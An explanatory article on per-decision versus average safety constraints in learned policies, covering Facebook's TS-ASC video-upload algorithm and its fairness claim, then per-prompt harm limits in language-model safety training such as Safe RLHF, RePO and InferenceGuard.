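# Safety constraints on every decision and the fairness of learned policies

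## What a safety constraint on every decision is

Companies and public agencies increasingly use software that learns from past data how to handle each new case, such as which treatment to suggest or what price to quote. A safety constraint on every decision requires the software to do almost as well in each case, on some measure of safety, as the old way of deciding would have done. Daulton, Singh and colleagues at Facebook argued in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) that such a constraint enforces fairness. They conceded that it would perpetuate the inequities of an unfair starting point, though without worsening them by more than a set tolerance.

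A safety constraint on every decision limits how much worse each kind of case can fare under a learned policy than under the old way of deciding. This is one sort of fairness. If the old decisions were unfair, the constraint does not force the gaps between people to stay, but it does not limit how much they can grow either.

### The parts of the constraint

An app that lets people send each other videos might pick a picture quality before each upload. A sharper video makes a larger file, which takes longer to send and leaves more time for the connection to drop or the sender to give up.

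The facts the app has recorded about an upload, such as the phone model and the type of network, are its *context*, written x. The quality the app picks is its *action*, a. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from the context, and the rule may involve chance. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) defines a policy as the probability of each action given what the decision-maker knows about a person, which covers both a fixed rule and a weighted coin toss. A *learned policy* is one that software has fitted to data.

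The app will usually have a policy already, perhaps a rule of thumb that an engineer wrote years ago. This is the *baseline policy*, and b is the action it would take in the same context. The company wants sharper videos, so picture quality is its *reward metric*, the outcome that the new policy is meant to raise. It does not want many more uploads to fail, so success is its *constraint metric*, c, the outcome that must not fall too far under the new policy. An upload counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected value of c is the probability of success. The *tolerance*, α, is the largest proportional fall below the baseline that the company will accept. With α = 0.05, it accepts a fall of up to 5%.

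The basic reason for using a baseline, given by Scauda and colleagues, is that harm is relative. Someone who knows only that an upload has a 70% chance of success cannot tell whether the new policy has hurt the sender. A baseline is also practical. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe it as the company's current strategy and point out that the company usually has plenty of data on how well that strategy performs.

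The "bandits" in that title are slot machines. A gambler who plays one machine does not find out what the others would have paid, and the app similarly gets no data on whether a failed upload would have gone through at a lower quality. Researchers call this kind of problem a *contextual bandit*. The software has to experiment to learn, and some experiments go badly. Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic only while the losses stay under a threshold. Much of the interest in baseline constraints comes from this worry about losses during learning, and only some of it from a concern with fairness.

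### On average, or in every case

The company can apply its tolerance in two ways. An *aggregate constraint* has to hold only for the average or the total over many decisions:

> average of E[c | x, a] over all cases ≥ (1 − α) × average of E[c | x, b] over all cases

An *instance-level constraint* has to hold at every decision, given that decision's context:

> E[c | x, a] ≥ (1 − α) E[c | x, b], for every x

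The expression E[c | x, a] means the expected value of c when the context is x and the action is a. The instance-level constraint requires that, given what the app has recorded about each upload, the chance of success at the quality the new policy picks is at least 1 − α times the chance at the quality the old policy would have picked. With α = 0.05, the new chance must be at least 95% of the old one.

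An example with two users shows how much these conditions differ. One user has a fast connection and the other a slow one, and they upload equally often. The table gives their chances of a successful upload.

| | Baseline policy | New policy | Minimum at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with the fast connection | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.855 |
| User with the slow connection | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.665 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

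The gain of the user with the fast connection cancels the loss of the user with the slow connection, so the average is unchanged and the new policy meets the aggregate constraint, even with a tolerance of zero. But the user with the slow connection has lost 0.08 out of 0.70, or about 11.4%, and has dropped below the minimum of 0.665. The policy fails the instance-level constraint for any tolerance below about 11.4%.

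*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms. Under a limit on the population average, slack in one context can offset a violation in another, where the decision is still unsafe. A limit on each context prevents this.

Compensation can also happen over time. In the constraint that Kazerouni and colleagues use, the running total of the new policy's expected rewards must always be at least 1 − α times the baseline's running total. They use one metric as both reward and constraint. A learner that builds up a margin above this minimum can therefore perform worse later. Suppose the baseline has a success rate of 0.80, the tolerance α is 0.05, and the learner copies the baseline for 100 uploads, for an expected total of 80. The next five uploads could then be certain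 to fail without violating the constraint, because the required total after 105 uploads is 79.8. The earlier margin does not help the people who send those five videos.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, close this loophole by requiring at least 1 − α times the baseline's expected reward in every round, which they call a tighter constraint. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where a good average over the whole trial does not help a patient who received a bad treatment. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same inequality.

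"Stage-wise", "step-wise" and "per-scenario" constraints are all instance-level constraints. Under these constraints, a lower cost at one step cannot offset an excess cost at another (*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, 2026). *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares software trained under an average limit with software trained under a per-scenario limit. Both limits are set at 0.05, so any difference between the results comes from the kind of constraint and not from its strictness.

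Constraints in this family also differ in how they set their limits, which matters a good deal for fairness. The inequality with α sets a *relative floor*, a minimum that is a share of what the same person would get under the baseline. Hu and colleagues instead cap the expected cost at one fixed number for every context. Applied to a benefit, a rule like theirs sets an *absolute floor*, a minimum that is the same for everyone and does not depend on the baseline. An absolute floor of 0.75 would require the app to improve the service for the user with the slow connection. The relative floor allows the app to leave that user at 0.70, or even go down to 0.665.

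### What the constraint protects

The constraint limits the expected cost of every decision, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than "every decision" suggests. Hu and colleagues state that a single realised cost can exceed their limit, because the guarantee concerns the probabilities that the policy sets before the outcome is known. In their example of a drug trial, the policy chooses each patient's dose at random, using only odds that keep the patient's risk of an adverse event below a threshold, but some patients will still have one.

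The expected value is also an average over everyone who shares a context. Suppose the app does not record whether the sender is on a moving train. People on trains and people at desks who have the same phone and network then share a context, and a new policy could satisfy the constraint while making things worse for the passengers and better for the people at desks. The instance-level constraint prevents gains in one context from offsetting losses in another, but gains and losses can still offset each other within a context. How much this happens depends on what the app records, so it is safer to say that the constraint protects each kind of case rather than each person.

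The learner has to estimate the true probabilities, and its estimates can be wrong. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a range of models that are plausible given the data, and allows an action only if it meets the constraint under all of them. When there is too little data, the algorithm stays close to the baseline action and adds a small amount of random variation to keep learning. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, but not with certainty.

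### Three meanings of "fair"

Whether such a constraint makes a policy fair depends on the definition of fairness, and work on learned decisions uses at least three.

A safety constraint can require that nobody does worse than under the status quo. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats a version of this as a fairness property in its own right. It models groups as parties to a bargain who fall back on a baseline if there is no deal, so a group has no reason to accept a deal that leaves it below its baseline. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. The baseline predicts the average income, and each group's score is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline that the model achieves. A well-known method, which minimises the largest shortfall of any group from its own best model, scores 82%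 for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions become worse than the baseline's. The paper's proposed method scores 57% for both groups. The well-known method was also designed to be fair to groups, so other kinds of fairness do not guarantee protection against loss.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) takes "do no harm" as its motto but uses the phrase in another sense. It rules out any policy that could be replaced by one better for one group and no worse for the other, then picks the fairest of the remaining policies. It compares each policy with the available alternatives, so a group may still end up worse off than it is today.

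A second idea of fairness is that outcomes should be equal across groups. Sometimes this means that each group receives favourable decisions, such as loans, at the same rate, which researchers call statistical parity. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, look at what the decisions lead to. A job-training scheme may admit two groups at the same rate, but one may benefit less because its members lack transport or have children to look after. In data from a real training programme, they found a gap of almost 20% between two demographic groups in the chance of getting an internship.

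The third idea is that similar people should be treated alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, makes this exact with a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. The more similar they are, the more similar their treatment must be. *Fairness in Learning* (2016), by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, gives a related rule for bandit problems, under which the software may never favour a worse applicant over a better one. This rule also applies at every decision, but it compares applicants with each other and uses no baseline. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues add that it does not require equal results for groups, so a population that is less creditworthy on average may receive fewer loans.

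The safety constraint covers only the first of these ideas, protection against loss. Both sides of the inequality refer to the same x, so it doesn't compare one person or group with another. A policy that gave both users a success rate of 0.80 would make their outcomes equal, but it would break the constraint at α = 0.05, because the success rate for the user with the fast connection may not fall below 0.855. Another user might have an equally fast connection but a phone model that the old rule of thumb handles badly, so that the baseline success rate is only 0.70. These two people are alike for the purpose of sending a video, but the constraint sets a minimum success rate of 0.855 for the first and 0.665 for the second.

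Some philosophers would therefore say that the constraint is not about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that Joel Feinberg distinguished in 1974 between comparative cases, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, and cases where it does not. Some writers use "fairness" only for the comparative kind and call the other kind "justice". That dispute is partly about words. A harder problem is that the constraint requires an account of what each person is due, and the only one it contains is the baseline. If the old policy served some people badly for no good reason, the low floor the constraint gives them is equally unjustified.

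The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that anyone who deals with victims of an injustice has a moral reason not to carry it forward, though other reasons can outweigh it. A company that sets its floors from an unjust baseline therefore has such a reason to reconsider them. But the constraint does not oblige the company to continue the injustice, because a floor is only a minimum. The constraint allows the company to close the gap by raising the user with the slow connection from 0.70 to 0.90 and leaving the other user at 0.90. It also allows the company to widen the gap by raising the user with the fast connection to 0.98 and leaving the other at 0.70.

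## Facebook's video uploads: the case behind the claim

In 2019 a Facebook service had to choose the picture quality of millions of video uploads a day. Daulton and colleagues built a learned policy for this choice, and they made their claim about fairness to explain its design. They tested the design on an artificial problem and then on live uploads.

### The choice and its limit

The policy uploads each video at 360p, 480p, 720p or 1080p, where the number is the height of the picture in pixels. It cannot exceed the quality of the original recording. The context consists of 39 features, including the phone's model and operating system, the type of connection (such as 2G or 3G), the download speed, the country, and the size and resolution of the video file. The baseline is the policy Facebook already had in production.

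The researchers expressed the goal of sharper videos without more failures as a numerical reward. A failed upload earns 0, and a successful upload at 360p earns 1. Each step up in quality adds a bonus of at most 0.05 for 480p, another 0.04 for 720p and another 0.03 for 1080p, so a successful 1080p upload earns at most 1.12.

Bonuses this small already discourage reckless choices. Suppose the old policy would pick 360p. Even with the largest bonuses, 1080p has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is more than 1/1.12, or about 89%, of the chance at 360p. Software that used the true chances to maximize expected reward would therefore never reduce an upload's chance of success by more than about 10.7% relative to the old policy, even without a safety constraint. The constraint lowers this maximum to α, which never exceeded 6% in the live tests.

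Daulton and colleagues could have limited the running total of failures, as Kazerouni and colleagues had done with rewards. They chose not to because a policy could then meet the limit overall and still make uploads less reliable for some groups. Their example is a policy that leaves the reliability of low-quality uploads unchanged and makes high-quality uploads fail more often. The people who lose out may well own better phones than average. "Fairness" here means that the improvement should not make any group worse off, even one that was well off to begin with.

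They write that they chose the instance-level constraint "because it enforces fairness". They concede that if the baseline policy is unfair, the constraint will "merely perpetuate those inequities", although it will "not exacerbate them by more than α". The inequality supports only the narrower claim that no kind of upload loses more than α of its baseline chance of success.

### How the algorithm chooses

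The researchers call their algorithm Thompson Sampling with Auxiliary Safety Constraints (TS-ASC). Thompson sampling is a way of experimenting while learning. The software tracks how plausible different models of the world are, given the data so far. For each decision, it draws one model at random, with more plausible models more likely to be drawn, and acts as if that model were true. While data are scarce, the draws differ a lot, so the software tries many different actions. As data accumulate, the draws and the resulting choices vary less.

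TS-ASC adds a filter to this procedure. For each upload, the algorithm does the following:

1. It reads the context and draws a model.
2. It looks up the action b that the baseline policy would take.
3. It uses the drawn model to estimate the chance of success for every action, and keeps the actions whose chance is at least 1 − α times the chance for b.
4. Among these, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same model.
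5. It records what happened and updates the plausibility of the models.

The table shows a worked example for one invented upload, with α = 0.05 and the largest bonuses. The old policy would pick 360p, which has a 0.80 chance of success under the drawn model. The minimum is therefore 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

| Quality | Estimated chance of success | Reward if successful | Expected reward | At least 0.76? |
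|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p (baseline) | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 | Yes |
| 480p | 0.780 | 1.05 | 0.819 | Yes |
| 720p | 0.765 | 1.09 | 0.834 | Yes |
| 1080p | 0.750 | 1.12 | 0.840 | No |

Plain Thompson sampling would choose 1080p, which has the highest expected reward. TS-ASC removes 1080p and chooses 720p. The baseline action always passes the filter, so the algorithm always has at least one action to choose from.

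Now suppose the old policy would have picked 480p for the same upload. The minimum drops to 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.741, 1080p passes, and TS-ASC chooses it. The phone, network and video are the same, but the upload is now more likely to fail because the old policy's choice was riskier. The concession about unfair baselines applies even at this scale.

The filter can also make mistakes, because it relies on a single drawn model. If that model's estimate of the chance of success at 1080p is 0.77 when the true chance is 0.70, 1080p passes and the sender loses 12.5% of the baseline chance, more than the permitted 5%. Draws vary most where data are scarcest, so people with rare phones or unusual networks are likely to be more exposed to such mistakes, at least until the software has data from more uploads like theirs.

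Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is only as accurate as the drawn model. They expect the estimates to become accurate over time as long as the reward and the constraint metric are correlated, but they leave the proof to future work. Uploads have this correlation built in, since a failed upload receives no reward.

Later theory addresses part of this problem. Moradipari and colleagues, whose algorithm allows an action only if it satisfies the constraint under every plausible model, also treat the case in which the constraint depends on an unknown quantity separate from the reward. Their results apply to problems where linear formulas describe the outcomes. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) criticises earlier work on safe contextual bandits for assuming that one action is very safe in every context. In practice an action that is safe in one context may be unsafe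 in another, so a more natural assumption is a safe policy, which can choose different actions in different contexts. Facebook's algorithm uses the baseline policy as its reference in this way, but the 2025 paper describes the theory of such problems as still open.

### The artificial test

The first experiment adapts a problem from Kazerouni and colleagues. The software can choose among 100 actions, called "arms", each described by four random numbers. Hidden weights turn these numbers into an expected reward and an expected value of the constraint metric, and the software receives only noisy measurements of both. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with new random numbers.

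The baseline policy takes the same arm at every step. To choose it, the researchers took the 30 arms with the highest expected reward, ranked them by the constraint metric and picked the 20th. The baseline therefore earns a good reward but does rather poorly on safety compared with the other arms in the top 30. They also made sure that the arm with the highest reward breaks the constraint, so an algorithm has to give up some reward to comply.

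No existing algorithm handled a reward together with a separate safety metric of this kind, so Daulton and colleagues adapted CLUCB2, an algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues, for comparison. CLUCB2 is more cautious than Thompson sampling. It uses the data to estimate a range of plausible values, then picks the arm with the best plausible reward, but only if the constraint would hold even in the worst plausible case. Otherwise it repeats the baseline action. The adapted versions apply the constraint to the safety metric and screen every arm instead of only the most promising one. CLUCB2-ASC-C applies the limit to the running total, and CLUCB2-ASC-I applies it at every step.

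The cumulative version earned far more than the baseline policy, but for larger values of α it broke the instance-level constraint more than 40% of the time. It still met the cumulative constraint because the margin from good steps made up for the violations. The strict version never broke the instance-level constraint, but it gained little because it hardly departed from the baseline. Its cautious test rejects almost everything while the range of plausible values is wide.

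TS-ASC came between the two. It also earned far more than the baseline, and by the end it had learned a policy that met the constraint with high probability. It broke the constraint slightly more often early on, while exploring, and occasional violations continued at every value of α because each decision depends on a random draw. In the single run that the paper plots in detail, with α = 0.01, TS-ASC soon settled on one arm that satisfied the constraint. The cumulative version kept alternating between arms that did and did not satisfy the constraint, and earned a higher reward by doing so.

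The researchers also measured how TS-ASC performed on the constraint metric over the last 100 steps, as a multiple of the baseline's value.

| Tolerance α | Average constraint value (baseline = 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2181 | 0.0097 |
| 0.01 | 1.2980 | 0.0097 |
| 0.001 | 1.3065 | 0.0096 |
| 0.0001 | 1.3077 | 0.0096 |

Smaller tolerances led to safer policies, but most of the change came between tolerances of 0.1 and 0.01. The values for the three smallest tolerances differ by no more than about one standard error. All four averages are well above the baseline, even though a tolerance of 0.1 would have allowed a value of 0.9. This is partly because 19 of the 30 arms with the highest rewards were safer than the one chosen for the baseline.

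Daulton and colleagues present the comparison between TS-ASC and the cumulative version under the heading "Fairness", but the experiment contains only time steps, with no people or groups. The same 100 arms are available throughout, the baseline never changes its choice, and the constraint as written for this test includes no context. When the cumulative version picks an unsafe arm, it does so at a particular time step, not for a particular kind of user. The test shows that a limit on the total lets good steps offset bad ones. The fairness argument concerns a policy that responds to people's characteristics and treats some kinds of people worse, which cannot happen when every step is alike.

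### The tests on live uploads

Live uploads come from different kinds of users. A video sent at 480p arrives at 480p, so the model had to predict only whether each upload would succeed. A small neural network condensed the features of the upload and the proposed quality into four numbers. A second statistical model, a Gaussian process, used these to estimate the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate was.

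The four numbers limit how finely the constraint can distinguish between uploads. If the network gives two kinds of phone nearly the same four numbers, the software will treat them almost as one context, even though it has recorded the kind of phone used for each upload.

The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to search for bonuses and a value of α, between 0 and 0.06, that would work well. This method uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Each trial was an A/B test, which compares users who get the new policy with users who keep the old one. The researchers aimed to keep as many 1080p recordings as possible at 1080p without letting the overall success rate fall below the baseline's.

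That condition is an aggregate constraint with a tolerance of zero, so the live tests combined two limits. The limit inside the algorithm let each kind of upload lose up to a fraction α of its chance of success. The limit on the search accepted such losses if gains elsewhere made up for them. Suppose again that two users upload equally often and have baseline success rates of 0.90 and 0.70. With α = 0.06, a policy that moved these rates to 0.942 and 0.658 would satisfy both limits. Daulton and colleagues had objected to this kind of offsetting, but here the limit inside the algorithm keeps it small.

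The search also used α differently from the fairness argument, where α is the largest loss the company is willing to impose on anyone. In the search, it was one of several settings to adjust until Facebook got the most 1080p video without losing reliability overall. The researchers note that the α inside the algorithm need not equal the tolerance the company wants, and that a stricter value may be sensible because random draws cause some violations. A company that cares about the limit for its own sake would have to fix the tolerance first and then check whether the policy respects it.

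The search measured success by the share of 1080p videos that kept their quality, which only people who record in 1080p can affect. Sharper videos for people with cheaper phones would not have directly counted in a setting's favor. The researchers expected the various measures of quality to be correlated, and they reported all of them to the system's designers.

α proved an effective control. When it was close to 0, overall reliability did not fall, whatever the bonus for 1080p. With a larger α and a larger bonus, more videos kept their 1080p quality, but more uploads failed. Every policy from plain Thompson sampling reduced reliability, while many of the constrained policies improved both quality and reliability. Both can improve if the old policy sometimes chose too high a quality and sometimes too low. The new policy can then prevent some failures by lowering the quality of those uploads,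 and raise the quality of others at little risk.

These results are good for Facebook's users as a whole. But Daulton and colleagues report only overall averages, with no results by device, network or country, although their features include all three. By their own argument, an average can hide losses for a group. They also do not report how success rates differed between groups under the old policy, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the baseline was unfair, or whether their concession about unfair baselines mattered in this case.

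The fairness claim thus rests on an argument rather than a measurement. The argument has some force, since an algorithm with accurate estimates would reject any quality that lowered an upload's chance of success by more than a fraction α of its baseline. But only data can show whether the estimates were accurate for groups such as old phones on 2G networks. The researchers could have checked this in the A/B tests by comparing the success rates of the new and old policies within each such group. The live tests also included no policy that had learned under an aggregate constraint alone, so they show that a constraint helped to preserve reliability, but not that a limit on every decision protected any group better than a limit on the average would have.

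### Later work at Meta

Three of the five researchers, Shaun Singh, Drew Dimmery and Eytan Bakshy, also worked on a Facebook system for playing videos, and the results for that system do include a comparison between groups. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that picks the quality of each few seconds of a video while someone watches it. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video stalls. The team tuned the software to improve average quality without increasing aggregate stalling time by more than 5%. For the live test, they then chose from the policies that reduced stalling most.

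Over a week and more than 30 million viewing sessions, the new policy raised the average bitrate, a measure of video quality, by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On networks slower than 500 kilobits per second, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The users with the worst service gained more than the average user, although the aggregate limit did not require it, so such a limit does not have to harm them. Mao and colleagues divided users only by network speed, and most of the traffic came from well-connected computers, so some other group may still have done worse.

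Another result from Mao and colleagues shows that a small change in the average can hide a much larger one in the worst cases. They replaced their neural network with a simpler formula that engineers could understand and check. In simulations, the average stall rate got 0.8% worse, while the rate at the 95th percentile, where stalling is worse than in 95% of cases, got 8.9% worse.

*Looper* (Markov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared platform for automated decisions, used that year by more than 90 product teams at Facebook's parent company, which was renamed Meta in 2021. The platform ran between 440 and 1,000 models at a time and made 4 to 6 million decisions per second. The paper cites the upload work as an example of Thompson sampling, not for its fairness constraint. The platform's safeguards apply to whole models. Engineers test a new model on a copy of the traffic, compare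 it with the old one in an A/B test, and withdraw it if it performs badly. During a shortage of server capacity, one team accepted a slight decline in a product metric to save 50% of its resources. Outside Meta, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022) cites the upload work as a safety method because it limits how far a second metric may fall below the status quo.

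A different Meta system comes closer to the concern about groups. In *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2021) present a tool that identifies which users benefit from a new product feature. One reason they give for looking beyond the average effect is to make sure that a feature does not help some individuals at the expense of others. The tool uses estimates of how each user would respond to sort users into segments, for example by how much they have clicked and viewed in the past week. It displays each segment as a bar, which is green if the feature's effect on the segment is positive, red if it is negative, and grey if it is not statistically significant.

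The tool shows losses but does not limit them. Its second stage builds policies to maximize the average outcome, with no minimum for any segment. A product team that sees a red bar can keep the old version of the feature for those users, but the system does not require this.

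## Language models: a safety limit on each prompt instead of the average

Developers of chatbots also have to choose between limiting average harm and limiting harm in every case. A *language model* is software that writes text in reply to a request, called a *prompt*. The prompt is the context, the answer is the action and the model is the policy. The reward metric is helpfulness. The constraint metric is harm, so its limit is a maximum instead of a minimum.

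### Two scores and an average limit

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A single score works badly when the most helpful answer is also harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does but is far more dangerous.

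They therefore asked paid annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgments to train a *reward model*, which scores helpfulness, and a *cost model*, which scores harm. An answer with a cost above zero counts as unsafe. The further the cost is below zero, the safer the answer.

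Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every answer, where C(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x:

> C(x, y) ≤ 0, for every prompt x and every answer y the model might give

This is even stricter than the instance-level constraint on uploads, which limited the expected outcome in each context. The researchers thought it too hard to guarantee for all possible answers, so they replaced it with an aggregate constraint. Apart from an adjustable margin, it reads:

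> average of C(x, y) over all prompts and answers ≤ 0

During training, the cost score gets more weight while the average is above the limit and less once the average is below it. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, an early open model, the share of its answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness of the average limit, called *safety compensation*. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. The first answer may be more restrictive than necessary, but that doesn't protect the person who receives the second.

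The remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0), before taking the average. A cost of −10 then counts as 0 and a cost of 5 still counts as 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. Making the first answer even safer, with a cost of −100, would not change this. The positive parts are never negative, so their average is zero only if every answer is safe. Limiting this average to zero is therefore the same as limiting the cost of every answer to zero.

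The training method, RePO, applies this idea as a penalty. At each step, it sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It uses the safe answers only to improve helpfulness. For the unsafe answers, it weighs helpfulness against harmfulness, and the weight on harmfulness can rise during training but never fall.

The penalty's weight has an upper limit, so in practice a large gain in helpfulness can still outweigh some harm. The model can also shift harm from one prompt to another as long as some remains. Two answers with harm scores of 10 and 0 receive the same total penalty as two with scores of 5 each, so a model could make one person's answer safer and another's unsafe while the penalty stays the same. RePO stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but it protects every prompt only if the total penalty reaches zero.

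### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored answers to a standard set of test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated answers to 100 of these prompts and to about 400 others on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger.

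| Starting model | Training method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
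| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92, well within a limit of zero, but about 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced this share to about 9%. It also slightly raised both models' helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

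The RePO and Safe RLHF training runs differed in more than the rectified penalty, although the researchers treat the comparison as a test of that penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves, but at different learning rates.

Another experiment tests safety compensation more directly. Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. They then trained it on these prompts five times with each method. At the end of training with the average limit, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe. With RePO, only a few were. The average limit alone puts little pressure on the model to become safer here, because the model meets it from the start.

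Even with RePO, safety varied greatly by subject. One set of prompts asks for dangerous advice, such as a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. GPT-4o rated 49% of Alpaca-7B's answers to this set as safe when the model was trained with RePO, and 22% when it was trained with Safe RLHF. On a set of only 40 controversial prompts, 80.5% of SACPO's answers were safe, compared with 67.5% of RePO's. These percentages do not apply to current chatbots, because both starting models are far weaker.

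### Later methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still limit an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a "rectified" penalty, but applies it after averaging the costs instead of before. Costs of −10 and 5 would average −2.5, so the penalty would be zero. The researchers state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because they expect a limit on the worst answer would make training brittle. Their cost scores run from 0 to 1, so a single very safe answer can offset less than it could on an unlimited scale.

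*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the average limit when the model answers prompts, without retraining it. In the main version, the model writes several candidate answers, and the software picks the one with the highest reward minus a multiple of its cost. The researchers calculate this multiple from a small sample of prompts so that the average cost meets the limit. They use the same multiple for every prompt, so if all the candidates for one prompt are harmful, the user still receives one of them.

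A probability guarantee can also apply to an average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside and train a model on the rest under a deliberately strict limit. They then use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper bound on the model's average harm score. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns no model, and the developers can keep the old one. In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. The guarantee assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Even if that assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average, so many individual answers can still be unsafe.

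Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole range of costs. Their starting model had an average cost close to zero, but only 55% of its answers were safe. Their method, RAD, ranks each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and aims for the new model to have a lower cost than the old one at every rank. The training formula rewards the total improvement, so it does not by itself rule out a higher cost at some ranks, though the researchers report that such reversals usually shrink during training. Five of the seven versions of RAD gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF. The best version reached 97%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF.

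RAD sorts each model's costs and compares them rank by rank, so it can miss harm on individual prompts. Suppose the old model's costs are −4 on one prompt and 6 on another, and the new model's are 5 and −5. Sorted, the old costs are −4 and 6 and the new ones are −5 and 5, so the new model has the lower cost at both ranks, even though the first prompt used to get a safe answer and now gets an unsafe one. RAD also brings back a baseline, because it measures improvement over the old model.

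*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm in each answer. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a harm budget of 10 and subtracts from it as the model writes. The amounts subtracted are never negative, so a harmless sentence cannot restore what a harmful one has used up. The method explores several continuations at once and heavily penalises any that exhaust the budget.

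In theory, the best policy under this scheme stays within budget with probability approaching one, if such a policy exists. The actual search, which tries only a limited number of continuations, kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for a model already trained with Safe RLHF. Ji and colleagues also tested methods that add a weighted safety penalty to the score. These could keep answers reasonably safe on average, but all of them broke the limit on some answers and were too cautious on answers that were already safe. These results, from different methods, support Peng and colleagues' account of safety compensation.

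### Errors in the cost model

RePO and InferenceGuard place an absolute limit on each answer, so an unfair old policy cannot lead to a worse limit for some people, as it could for uploads. Training discourages large departures from the starting model, so some of that model's behavior may remain, but it does not change the limit.

However, the limit is only as fair as the scores it uses. Dai and colleagues report that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors on their own prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe. Their own cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these, so the older cost model rejected at least 620 answers that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues were promoting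 a rival cost model, and their prompts included attempts to trick the software, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use.

They give two explanations for why the older cost model scores some safe answers as unsafe. First, it reacts to alarming words even in harmless answers. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the model scored the answer as unsafe although it advised calling a locksmith. Second, the annotators' rankings teach the model to give the less safe of two answers a higher cost, even if both are safe. Five answers to one prompt yield ten such comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero.

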